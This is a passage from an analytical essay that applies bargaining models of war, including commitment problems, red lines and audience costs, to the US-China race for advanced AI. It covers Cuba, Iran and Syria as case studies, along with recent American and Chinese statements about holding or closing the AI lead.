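A rise to 0.35 leaves peace intact, and a rise to 0.40 brings war. The turning point is about 0.39.

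In the second column, the declining state gives up 5, half the value of the entire prize, to fight a war that leaves it only 0.1 better off than not attacking. It would not attack if it could count on a little over 11% of the prize in later periods instead of 10%. The rising state would gladly agree to that share, but it has no way to bind itself to the agreement.

Fearon points out that the declining state fears a future peace in which it has to accept whatever the stronger side demands, rather than a future attack. The declining state also has its own commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no need to attack in the first.

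### How large and how fast

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. In general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power during one period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting, so the speed of the shift matters as well as its size.

Suppose the rising side's chance of winning in the example still goes from 0.30 to 0.40, but stops at 0.35 for one period on the way. The left side of Fearon's condition is then 0.015 for the first step and 0.01 for the second. Both are below 0.05, so there is no war. The declining state ends up just as weak, but at each step the rising state can compensate it for the next small loss.

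A period here is best understood as the time the two sides need to adjust their terms. The United States and China can renegotiate many times if AI shifts the balance between them over ten years, but they probably can't renegotiate at all if a laboratory's system begins improving itself and the balance shifts in a month.

Whether a shift in power leads to war also depends on whether the damage from war is a one-time loss or a lasting one. In Fearon's model it is a one-time loss, which very patient states hardly notice beside an endless stream of benefits, so almost any rise in a rival's power is enough to start a war. Powell criticizes a related model of Fearon's on this point, and often assumes instead that war permanently destroys a fraction *f* of the prize. Patient states then fight only if the rising side's chance of winning increases by more than *f*/(1 − *f*). If war destroys 5% of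 the prize, an increase of just over 5 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 20%, the increase must exceed 25 points. If it destroys half or more, patient states never fight, because the chance of winning can't increase by more than 100 points.

Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns believed he would use the advantage to demand more. Limits on AI have the same drawback, since a country that gives up advanced chips or stops a training run may have less bargaining power in the next negotiation. Fearon later showed that such bargaining can stay peaceful if small concessions change the balance of power only slightly. Powell adds that a sudden jump in power can make bargaining fail, although the jump must be fairly large if war does lasting damage. This is a reason to negotiate many modest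 limits rather than one threshold that everybody believes is decisive.

Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. If deterring a rival means heavy spending for ever, attacking may look cheaper. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953. In Powell's model, at least one of two patient states will prefer war if war would destroy a smaller share of their resources than the two together spend on arms. This comparison fits AI less well than missiles, because a data centre built for deterrence can also earn money.

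### When war costs more than it could win

Fearon's formula works only while the rising side's later demand, *p*<sub>2</sub> + *c*(1 − *d*), is no more than the whole prize. Suppose war costs the declining state 8 instead of 5. Its 70% chance of winning is worth 7, so war is worth −1. The formula still predicts war after a rise to 0.45, but only because it assigns the declining state a negative share of the prize in later periods. A share cannot be negative, so the declining state will give in rather than fight.

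Nuclear war would be far worse for a state than losing any share of the gains from AI. By this reasoning, a declining state would knowingly start one only if it expected peace to be worse than losing its entire share.

Some governments might expect exactly that. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "trampling" for the case in which a country with overwhelming AI threatens another's survival. Fearon's model leaves this out, but it is easy to add. If the cost of war stays at 8, the declining state counts trampling as a loss of 20, and losing a war would also lead to trampling, then war now is worth −7 (a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of −20, less the cost of 8). If peace is certain to end in trampling in the next period, it is worth at most 1 − (0.9 × 20), or −17, so the declining state attacks.

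If trampling is only a possibility, and the alternative is to receive nothing, the declining state attacks when it puts the chance of trampling above about 44%. These numbers are only illustrative, but an assurance can be useful without being fully believed, because it only has to bring the perceived chance below the point at which war looks better.

### Who is rising?

A country is "rising" if its power is expected to grow, whatever its current rank, so either side of the AI race can be the rising one.

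If the leader in an AI race seems about to pull ahead for good, it is the rising power and the laggard is the declining one. If the United States were in front, China would have a motive for preventive action and reason to doubt American promises of restraint. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this danger follows from the usual case for racing. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage should expect rivals to consider stopping the project by force, unless they do not understand what is at stake, the project stays secret, or they think they can win the race. A rival might attack without wanting a nuclear war, believing that a limited strike with cyberattacks or conventional weapons would lead only to a limited war.

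Patell and Guest argue that American promises would be hard to believe for two reasons. First, power would shift, so a penalty that looks severe today might not deter a country from breaking its promise once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take office and leaders with more power may come to want different things. Fearon's argument depends only on the shift in power, because even a government whose motives never changed would have a reason to demand more once it could.

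If the laggard is catching up, the leader is the declining power. Washington then has the motive to act early, and Beijing's promises are the ones that lack credibility. Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, notes that even a state that already had AGI might attack to keep its advantage. This case is usually less frightening than the first, because a laggard that draws level takes away the leader's extra bargaining power but doesn't put the leader at its mercy unless it then moves well ahead.

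The two governments might also disagree about which side is gaining. Washington could expect China to catch up while Beijing expects America to pull away. Each would then think it was declining and had a reason to act soon, and neither would see why it should be the one to offer assurances. Fearon's model excludes this by assuming that both sides know *p*<sub>2</sub>. Estimates of the American lead range from three months to a year and a half, so that assumption is doubtful for AI.

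It is also possible that neither rival feels it is declining. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first because they expect to make better use of it afterwards. In that case, they would want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them.

In both Fearon's and Powell's models, the rising side wants peace because it expects to be stronger later. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that this does not fit some important cases. Germany and Japan were weak but rising before the Second World War, and both went to war. So a rival that is catching up in AI will not necessarily wait until it is stronger.

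### How likely is a preventive attack?

Experts disagree widely. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*) at the high end, and Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at RAND at the low end.

On the most pessimistic view, no promise could survive the arrival of superintelligence. Hendrycks and a co-author argue that states cannot trust their rivals not to use it against them. If so, a state that waits risks its survival, and states have good reason to threaten sabotage against any rival that seeks dominance. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility that states could build trust deliberately. Their objection is fair, though they admit that credible restraint is difficult in the hardest case, where everybody is certain that America alone will get such power.

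Burdette, Mueller and two other RAND researchers summed up their view in the title of a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Mueller explains that AI would have to give leaders a motive to use force, and deterrence would also have to fail, so that they judged an attack to be worth its risks. Discussions of AI and war tend to focus on the motive.

An attack would also face practical obstacles. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, notes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

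These obstacles weaken the analogy with Fearon's model. In the model, the winner of a war decides the division permanently. A country that bombed some of its rival's data centres would only delay its rival, and would then face an angrier opponent with better defences. A state that expects to gain six months should accept much less risk than one that expects to settle the matter permanently.

But limited attacks also do the attacker little harm. If the cost in the example fell from 5 to 1, even the rise to 0.35 would lead to war. A covert cyberattack might hardly hurt the attacker if the victim could not tell who was responsible. The practical objections are therefore strongest against open strikes on a nuclear power's territory and much weaker against deniable sabotage, which might begin long before anyone was close to superintelligence.

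A middle view takes the danger seriously without treating war as the likely outcome. On this view, a country could tolerate a rival's superintelligence if it were sure of keeping its independence and sharing the new wealth, and it would much prefer that to risking nuclear war. But it has no reason to believe a rival who promises these things, because nobody could punish the rival for breaking the promise after winning the race. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether states can make such promises binding before either gains a decisive strategic advantage. This view seems more persuasive than either extreme, provided that such an advantage is possible.

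### Could AI overturn nuclear deterrence?

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that first strikes cannot be tested and that defences are leaky. These arguments imply that *p*<sub>2</sub> may hardly rise where a nuclear power's survival is concerned.

Before nuclear weapons, he writes, the bigger and more skilful side could expect to win a major war. War between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, so the side that cares more can outbid the side with the better army. A country cares a great deal about its own existence, so an AI-equipped rival would struggle to coerce it on that question, however large the rival's economy or drone fleet.

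The weaker side could also respond by disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, multiplying decoys or hiding weapons in the sea. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences could not stop, apparently in part because it worries about American defences. Fearon accepts that such responses would create new dangers. He considers a planned first strike unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will shoot first.

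He finds it more plausible that AI could matter in smaller disputes. An early advantage in targeting or cyberwarfare could help a country seize marginal territory, or help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Such a shift in power could cause a commitment problem over Taiwan even if neither China nor the United States could ever conquer the other.

Fearon also expects delays between a brilliant military idea and a working weapon, because people must build factories, train troops and settle thousands of small disputes about how to do it. Mueller assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s, and would then take more than a few years to spread through the major economies and armed forces. AGI may arrive sooner than he assumed, but the delay after it arrives matters more for this argument, since a slow shift in power is easier to bargain over. The delay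 is less reassuring for cyberattacks, which need no factories.

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence because the argument for racing depends on that assumption, and they examine what follows. They do not try to refute Fearon's argument. If he is right, their warning about preventive war is much weaker, but so is the claim that America must win the race to avoid domination.

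### Why a mistaken belief may be enough

In Fearon's example, the rivals should stay at peace if the rising side's chance of winning will increase to 0.35. But if the declining side expects that chance to reach 0.40, it will attack. An overestimate of five percentage points is therefore enough to cause an avoidable war.

Patell and Guest list three things that a rival would have to believe before it expected trampling: that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it to trample others. If Beijing gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the overall chance would be 12.5%, well below the 44% at which the declining state attacked in the earlier example. At 80% each, the overall chance would be 51%, and that state would attack even if all three beliefs were false.

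The rising side cannot easily correct such a mistake. States usually have reason to exaggerate their strength, but one that fears a preventive attack has reason to play down its prospects, so its denials are hard to believe. Public statements by American executives have not helped. In a 2024 essay, Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and Katzke and Futerman argue that such language gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry. Foreign governments may also treat a company's achievements as the state's. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers took it as evidence of American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest cite.

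Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, found that the odds of an attack depend on what leaders believe about the technology. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack, while saying little would leave them unprepared. Advisers can hardly stay silent now that heads of state talk openly about winning the race. Silence would also keep leaders from hearing the best reason to accept limits, which is that an accident could ruin their own country as well as their rival's. The worst case is probably a leader who has heard that AI will make the winner supreme but not that it could also endanger the winner.

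## What does declaring a red line do to the side that declares it, and to its rival?

A government that fears a rival's rise can take a middle course between attacking and waiting by declaring a red line that it hopes never to have to enforce. But a government often loses more by carrying out a threat than the matter in dispute is worth, and a rival that knows this can ignore the threat.

The economist Thomas Schelling's classic answer is to give up one's own freedom to retreat. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and whoever swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to.

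Presidents cannot remove their own ability to back down, so they usually make a public declaration instead. This works through audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for backing down from a public statement.

### The price of retreat

Suppose a red line protects something worth 4 to the government that declares it, and enforcing the line would mean a loss of 10. If the rival crosses, the declarer ends up with −6 if it enforces the line and 0 if it backs down. It will back down, so the rival can cross safely. If backing down also carries an audience cost, *a*, the declarer ends up with −*a* when it backs down, and enforcement becomes the better choice once *a* exceeds 6.

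If *a* is 8 and the rival knows it, a rival that fears enforcement will stay behind the line, so the declarer keeps its 4 and never incurs the 8. But if the rival crosses anyway, the declarer must choose between −6 and −8. Staying silent would have left it with 0. With these numbers, declaring the line is better than staying silent only if the rival is more than 60% likely to comply.

An audience cost of 3 can leave the declarer worse off than having none. It is too small to make enforcement worthwhile, so a rival who knows the payoffs will cross the red line, and the declarer will lose 3 for not enforcing it.

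### Two lines that cannot both hold

A rival can declare a red line too. For example, one country might say it will not let the other train an AI system above a certain size, and the other might say it will retaliate against any interference with its training. The stake is worth 4 to each. In a clash, each side loses 10 and has an even chance of winning the stake, so a clash is worth −8 to each. If both give way, they share the stake equally.

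| | Neither has declared a line | Both have, and *a* is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 2 each | −7 each |
| One gives way | 0 to that side, 4 to the other | −9 to that side, 4 to the other |
| Both stand firm | −8 each | −8 each |

In the first column, a country facing a firm opponent gives way, because 0 is better than −8. A country that alone declares a line therefore gets the whole stake, so each has a reason to declare first. In the second column, standing firm is better whatever the other side does. A country that stands firm gets 4 instead of −7 if its rival gives way, and −8 instead of −9 if its rival stands firm. Their declarations have created a prisoner's dilemma, in which the two countries clash although both would rather have given way together. Each could have had 2 if neither had declared a line.

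A country that hears its rival's declaration in time should keep quiet and accept a payoff of 0. The two can clash if both declare at once, or if the second to declare doesn't believe the first. If neither can hear the other before deciding, the game has an equilibrium in which each declares a line 20% of the time and they clash 4% of the time.

Fearon's 1994 article on audience costs, which started most of the later research, reached a similar conclusion. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) explains that in his model, war can follow if both sides lock themselves in before either learns which is more determined. Robert Kennedy feared this kind of lock-in during the Cuban missile crisis. He thought that if the Soviet foreign minister announced the missiles before President Kennedy could speak, Moscow would be committed to keeping them, so he suggested issuing an American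 statement first.

The 1962 border war between India and China may be the closest postwar example of such a trap. In 1959 Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, published his uncompromising letters to Beijing, and the Indian public was furious with China. He reportedly told a colleague that he would lose his office if he gave up the disputed land. Both armies moved forward, and China attacked. But Snyder and Borghard doubt that publicity trapped Nehru, because he took a hard line throughout and both he and the public expected India to win.

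### Do leaders really pay for backing down?

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) reports an experiment in which more than a thousand American adults read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had promised to stay out and did so. Others read that the president had threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. In both versions the invader won and the United States sent no troops, so the only difference was the broken threat. Of those who read about the broken threat, 49% disapproved of the president, compared with 33% of the others. Disapproval was higher when the president had escalated further before retreating.

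Those 16 points are good evidence that audience costs exist, but they don't show that the costs are large enough to make a threat credible. In the example above, *a* must exceed 6, and Tomz has shown only that it is greater than zero. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) makes this objection and reports two survey experiments that measure approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

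Snyder and Borghard also suspect that a survey makes a broken threat more noticeable than real news coverage would, and they looked for audience costs in history instead. They reviewed crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state, including 54 that involved the United States, and studied in detail four that should have suited the theory. They found hardly any sign that voters had punished a leader for the empty threat itself.

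Their clearest case is the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain and France gave Egypt 12 hours to accept their troops along the canal. Egypt refused, and the two countries bombed its airfields, landed a small force and then stopped within days under American financial pressure. Yet 53% of Britons soon said they agreed with how Anthony Eden, the prime minister, had handled the situation, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In September only 34% had supported an ultimatum backed by troops, while 49% had opposed one. Voters seem to have cared more about avoiding a war than about whether Eden kept his word.

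President Carter suffered politically for his handling of the 1979–81 hostage crisis in Iran, but the public had turned hawkish before he did. Nine days before his clearest threat of military action, a poll found that 77% of Americans thought it was a big mistake not to have given Iran an ultimatum in the first 72 hours. The public would probably have punished him for weakness even if he had never made a threat.

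Defenders of the theory reply that sensible leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the largest audience costs never appear in the record. This is a fair point, and four detailed cases are not many. But leaders who avoid binding threats cannot be getting much leverage from them, which limits what the theory can explain. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no case in which a threat committed a leader who was not already committed.

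Leaders can also justify backing down from a red line. Levendusky and Horowitz, whose experiments Snyder and Borghard discuss, found that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when a president can point to new information that made retreat prudent. Because AI is developing quickly, leaders should be able to find such information easily.

The rival has to understand the audience, too. According to research that Snyder and Borghard cite, Mao took criticism of China in the Indian press as a sign of the Indian government's intentions because he did not appreciate how pluralist India was. To judge an American threat about AI, an official in Beijing would have to guess whether American voters would notice if the president dropped it. The evidence suggests that audience costs can tip a close decision, but it gives little reason to expect a speech to make a leader fight over something that was not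 otherwise worth fighting for.

### What makes a line hold?

If a speech binds its speaker only loosely, the design of the line matters more. A rival can't respect a limit it can't identify, so a clear demand usually helps. Being vague about the punishment does less harm, and it lets the declarer choose a response that fits the offence. Governments often combine a clear demand with a vague punishment. Between 1971 and 2000, 74% of threats of economic sanctions specified the demand, but only 47% specified the consequences. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often.

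Even a simple word can leave a loophole in a promise. In the 1960s Israel promised that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 its ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, explained to American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or announced would not count as introduced, a definition that allowed Israel to have a bomb without breaking its promise.

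The side that declares a red line also has to judge correctly whether its rival has crossed it. The Reagan administration threatened Nicaragua over Soviet fighter aircraft, then dropped the threat when it realised Moscow was not sending any.

A rival can also weaken a threat by advancing in small steps. If it takes the stake of 4 in eight steps, each step is worth only 0.5. Enforcement still means a loss of 10, so at each step the audience cost would have to exceed 9.5 instead of 6. The audience cost is also likely to be lower than before, because few voters will be angry about such a small step. Borders and first uses of a weapon make good red lines because a rival cannot cross them partway.

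It is also easier to stop a rival from doing something than to make it undo what it has done. Carter warned Iran of "extremely grave" consequences if it harmed the hostages or put them on trial, and there is reason to believe Tehran heeded the warning. His threats failed to make Iran release them. A government that refrains from an act can claim it never intended to act, but one that reverses course has visibly given in. Explicit military threats make it harder for the target to comply, because they put its honour at stake as well as the declarer's.

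This is why both sides need a way to retreat. A leader can say that the rival's act was not the kind the threat covered, or that some milder response has already carried out the threat. If such excuses cut the audience cost in the table above from 9 to 4.5, retreat becomes better than a clash, and one side can give way. But a rival who expects the excuse will take the threat less seriously.

A red line can still be useful to the side that declared it for a while after a rival crosses it. The rival does not know whether it will be punished, and its fear is greatest soon after the violation. The declarer can use that fear by quickly offering not to punish the rival in return for a concession. If it waits, the rival may conclude that nothing will happen.

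The last requirement is assurance that a rival who complies will be spared the punishment. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force, which is concerned with an enemy's strength, from coercion, which exploits what the enemy wants and fears. Coercion can't work if the enemy would be no better off giving in. Suppose that crossing a line would gain a rival 5 but bring a punishment worth −20, for a total of −15. If the rival expects the same punishment with probability *r* even if it complies, complying is worth −20*r*. Once *r* is above 75%, the rival does better by crossing, even if it is certain that the declarer will carry out the threat.

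Making a threat more believable can make it less effective as a deterrent. Moving bombers into range persuades a rival that it will be attacked if it crosses the line, but may also persuade it that it will be attacked even if it doesn't, which leaves it less reason to hold back.

Audience costs may support the assurance as well. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that voters who dislike inconsistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Takei concludes from a 2025 survey experiment, which Patell and Guest cite, that audience costs can make assurances credible. This is encouraging for ordinary disputes, where the gain from breaking a promise is modest.

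### Cuba, Iran and Syria

President Kennedy declared his red line on Cuba under pressure from Republicans who said the Soviet Union was putting missiles there. On 4 September 1962 he said there was no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles on the island and warned that if such missiles were there, "the gravest issues would arise", according to Teaching American History's *Statement on Cuba*. His adviser McGeorge Bundy later said the White House had issued the warning for domestic reasons and had not seriously expected Moscow to do anything so crazy.

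Kennedy's warning was clear about what was forbidden, but it came after the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had already decided to send the missiles. Khrushchev's foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had told him they would cause a "political explosion" in America. On 16 October, after a spy plane had photographed the sites, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said the month before "that we don't care". Because he had said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would increase the risks.

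Kennedy's vagueness about how he would respond now helped him. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, pointed out, "We said we'd act." That did not have to mean an invasion, so a naval blockade could count as keeping the president's word. Kennedy also had time to think because, as George stresses in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, the Americans found the missiles before they were ready to fire. He later said he would probably have chosen less prudently if he had had to act within 24 hours.

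The two governments kept talking during the Cuban missile crisis. *Cable from Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko* (1962) describes a White House meeting on 18 October, when Kennedy knew about the missiles but had not yet said so. Four days later, Kennedy accused Moscow of defying "my own public warnings to the Soviets on September 4 and 13" (*Kennedy's radio and television address (excerpts)*). The settlement gave Khrushchev an assurance and a way to back down. He removed the missiles, and Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey. The secrecy protected Kennedy from looking like an unreliable ally. Sachs, in *Threats of War, Chances for Peace*, credits Kennedy with turning the crisis into the start of arms control, with the test ban treaty of 1963.

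Unlike the Soviet Union, which crossed Kennedy's red line before hearing it, Iran heard Benjamin Netanyahu's and found a way around it. In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister held up a cartoon of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line near the top to mark the point at which Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to make the material for a bomb quickly. Hymans and Gratias explain that President Obama would not accept an Iranian weapon, while Netanyahu would not accept the capability to build one, a position that implicitly treated a sufficient quantity of highly enriched uranium as equivalent to a bomb.

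*Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh, 2012) argued that such limits would help diplomacy and prevent conflict, because Iran had so far advanced cautiously. Iran's behavior partly supports this. It kept its stock of medium-enriched uranium gas below Netanyahu's limit, in part by converting some of it into another form. But it also installed more and better centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to make a bomb from a smaller stock without crossing the line.

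In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) argues that the early effort to stop Iran from getting a bomb focused too much on setting a red line, and that debates about red lines neglect the other side's goals. The American Interest's *Why “Red Lines” Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* argues that the lines kept moving, which damaged the credibility of the governments that drew them.

Negotiations with Iran continued after Netanyahu declared his red line. Iran accepted an interim deal in 2013 and a full agreement in 2015, in which it limited its programme in return for relief from sanctions. But the United States left the agreement in May 2018 and then pressed Iran to keep to its terms. CSIS's *Seeing Red in Trump's Iran Strategy* notes that this drew some incredulity abroad. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites two days before a scheduled round of talks between Iran and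 the United States, and the United States joined the bombing later that month. After the withdrawal and the bombing, Iran will probably ask for more than a promise in any future deal.

Obama's line on Syria was the vaguest of the three about what it forbade. In August 2012 he said that his calculations would change if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", but he didn't specify how many that meant. In June 2013 the White House concluded that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, and in response promised the rebels more help. That August a much larger attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American count.

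Obama prepared to strike, then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse. Within weeks, Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons under a deal between Washington and Moscow, and international teams removed or destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of them. Critics often cite the request to Congress as the moment when American threats lost all credibility, but Syria's concession is hard to explain if Syria and Russia had stopped believing that Obama might attack. The disarmament was incomplete, however. Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, and President Trump responded with cruise missiles.

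Talks survived all three declarations, at least for a time, and in Cuba and Syria the violation led to a deal. Three famous cases can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that cooperation can survive a broken red line if the violator still fears punishment and expects a better outcome from giving way. Iran's case shows how quickly a deal can fail when giving way no longer promises a better outcome.

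### Where would a line in AI go?

Unlike a missile site, which either exists or doesn't, AI systems improve by degrees. Each new model is somewhat better than the last at writing code, finding security flaws or doing research, so developers would normally approach a limit in small steps, whether or not they intended to evade it. Patell and Guest point out that the capabilities that would most alarm a rival may emerge as a by-product of general progress. A company could cross a line by accident and discover it only when testing the finished model. Its government would then face a demand to undo something already done, as Khrushchev did.

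Governments could draw the line at something easier to count, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act does this, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. This threshold is clear but has the same weakness as Netanyahu's limit on uranium. Better algorithms get more capability from the same computation, just as better centrifuges got Iran closer to a bomb with the same stock. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the rival would see each cut as a new demand.

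Much AI work is also hidden. The United States found the Cuban missiles with a camera, but Patell and Guest write that a country might have to track large amounts of computing hardware across a rival's territory to be sure it had no secret AI system. And if the red line forbids "deploying" such a system, a company that keeps its best model for internal use could plausibly argue, as Rabin did about untested bombs, that it hasn't crossed the line.

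The two governments also have not agreed on which capability would be intolerable, so each can sincerely accuse its rival of crossing a line the rival never accepted.

Audience costs are also likely to be weakest when the stakes are highest. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if doing so benefited the country. If a leader valued dominance at 100 and lost only 9 by breaking a promise, the promise would not reassure a rival.

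Some limits would avoid most of these problems because they concern acts instead of capabilities. One example is a red line against using AI to break into a rival's nuclear command system. A single intrusion would clearly violate it, though the victim would still have to detect the intrusion and work out who was responsible. If the line is against a rival becoming too capable, no single event would clearly cross it, and the declarer would have to decide for itself, on partial evidence, when the rival had gone too far.

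## What happens when a leader says that no rival may catch up?

In a no-catch-up declaration, a speaker says it will not let a rival equal or overtake its side in AI. A government that worries about a rival's overall progress can make this declaration instead of drawing a red line. American officials have made similar statements since 2022, and Anthropic has published its own version. A rival can satisfy a no-catch-up declaration only by staying behind, whereas it can respect a ban on attacking nuclear command systems and still do nearly everything else it wants.

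### From a modest lead to the largest possible one

The United States used to take a "sliding scale" approach to export controls, trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead, according to *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). Sullivan, President Biden's adviser, said on 16 September 2022 that this no longer suited the times and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He added that the measures against Russia had shown that controls could also "impose costs on adversaries". Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

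The first big chip controls came less than a month later. Every high-end chip has some connection to the United States, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, so Washington could try to stop China from using, making or developing such chips. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) describes the aim as freezing China's advanced chip production and supercomputing.

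President Trump kept the goal and stated it more strongly. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The plan treats denying adversaries advanced computing power as a matter of national security. It proposes using location features on chips to check that they are not in prohibited countries, and using secondary tariffs to pressure allies that sell China what America won't.

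In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and President Trump made several statements about America's AI race with China. On the 8th, Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. On the 13th, Trump said of the American lead that he wanted "to keep it that way", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The next day he posted that America was leading China and all others "and will continue to do so", a line quoted in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*. After Xi Jinping's visit, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", CBS News reported.

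David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, was less confident about the size of the lead. In June he had put it at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September he said that if America paused all development, China would "race ahead" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). But he also told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down on their own if their unreleased models were frightening enough, since they were setting the frontier. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* quotes the post, in which he called China "very unlikely to join a global agreement". He objected to regulation and to relying on Beijing, but not to a company choosing to be careful.

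The companies' version is more detailed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, argues that America and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped chip smuggling, cut off China's access to chips in foreign data centres and prevented Chinese companies from copying American models. In September, Amodei combined this goal with his call for pacing, saying he wanted "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that democracies would have room to slow down, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

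### A goal is not yet a threat

None of these speakers said what the United States would do to China if China caught up. Bessent came closest to implying a threat, because a government that thinks nothing else would matter if China caught up might do almost anything to prevent it. But he seems to have meant his remarks for Americans who object to data centres near their homes.

These statements therefore set a goal, which the United States pursues mainly by withholding resources. A red line would name a forbidden act and the response to it. The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 is much closer to a red line, though it mostly binds parties other than the rival. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that would give companies based in China, or in certain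 other countries, more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a government tolerates evasion, Washington may restrict imports from its country or blacklist companies there. Officials abroad, in Malaysia for example, can therefore tell from the rule roughly what to avoid.

In his post, Trump doesn't say how the United States measures its lead, what it would do if the lead shrank, or what China would get for accepting second place. This vagueness makes it easy for him to retreat from the goal, since he can always say that America is still ahead, but it also leaves China without any assurance.

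### China's answers

On 25 October 2022, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily (2022) contrasted Sullivan's phrase with Washington's claim that the new controls were about military uses, and concluded that America was "weaponizing tech before its application for any purpose".

In September 2026 Beijing criticised Amodei, although he was asking for a slowdown as well as a lead. The Foreign Ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook".

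A month later Global Times published a fuller argument by the director of a cyberspace institute at Fudan University in Shanghai. The writer accuses Washington of "hegemonic anxiety", which means treating a narrower gap as an attack. On this view, America feels safe only while nobody can challenge it, so it tries to hold China back. China responds by becoming more self-reliant, which Washington sees as a new threat and answers with more restrictions. The writer also fears that America could use the language of arms control to write its present advantage into international rules.

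This fear helps explain why Beijing rejects a slowdown. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told CBS News that China's government sees the idea as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". An account linked to state media said the United States must show that safety rules bind its own companies before serious talks can begin.

Meanwhile, Chinese leaders have kept offering to cooperate. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists their statements. In October 2023 the Foreign Ministry supported talks on an international institution to govern AI. In November 2024 Xi agreed with Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition" at Davos in January 2025, and in July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute, wants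 an international halt to superintelligence, so it has a reason to pick the most hopeful quotations. Even so, none of the government statements on its list commits China to a limit on how fast it develops AI.

### What American steps caused

Some Chinese reactions were clearly prompted by American statements, since China Daily quoted Sullivan and the Foreign Ministry was answering Amodei. It is much harder to show that American declarations changed what China did.

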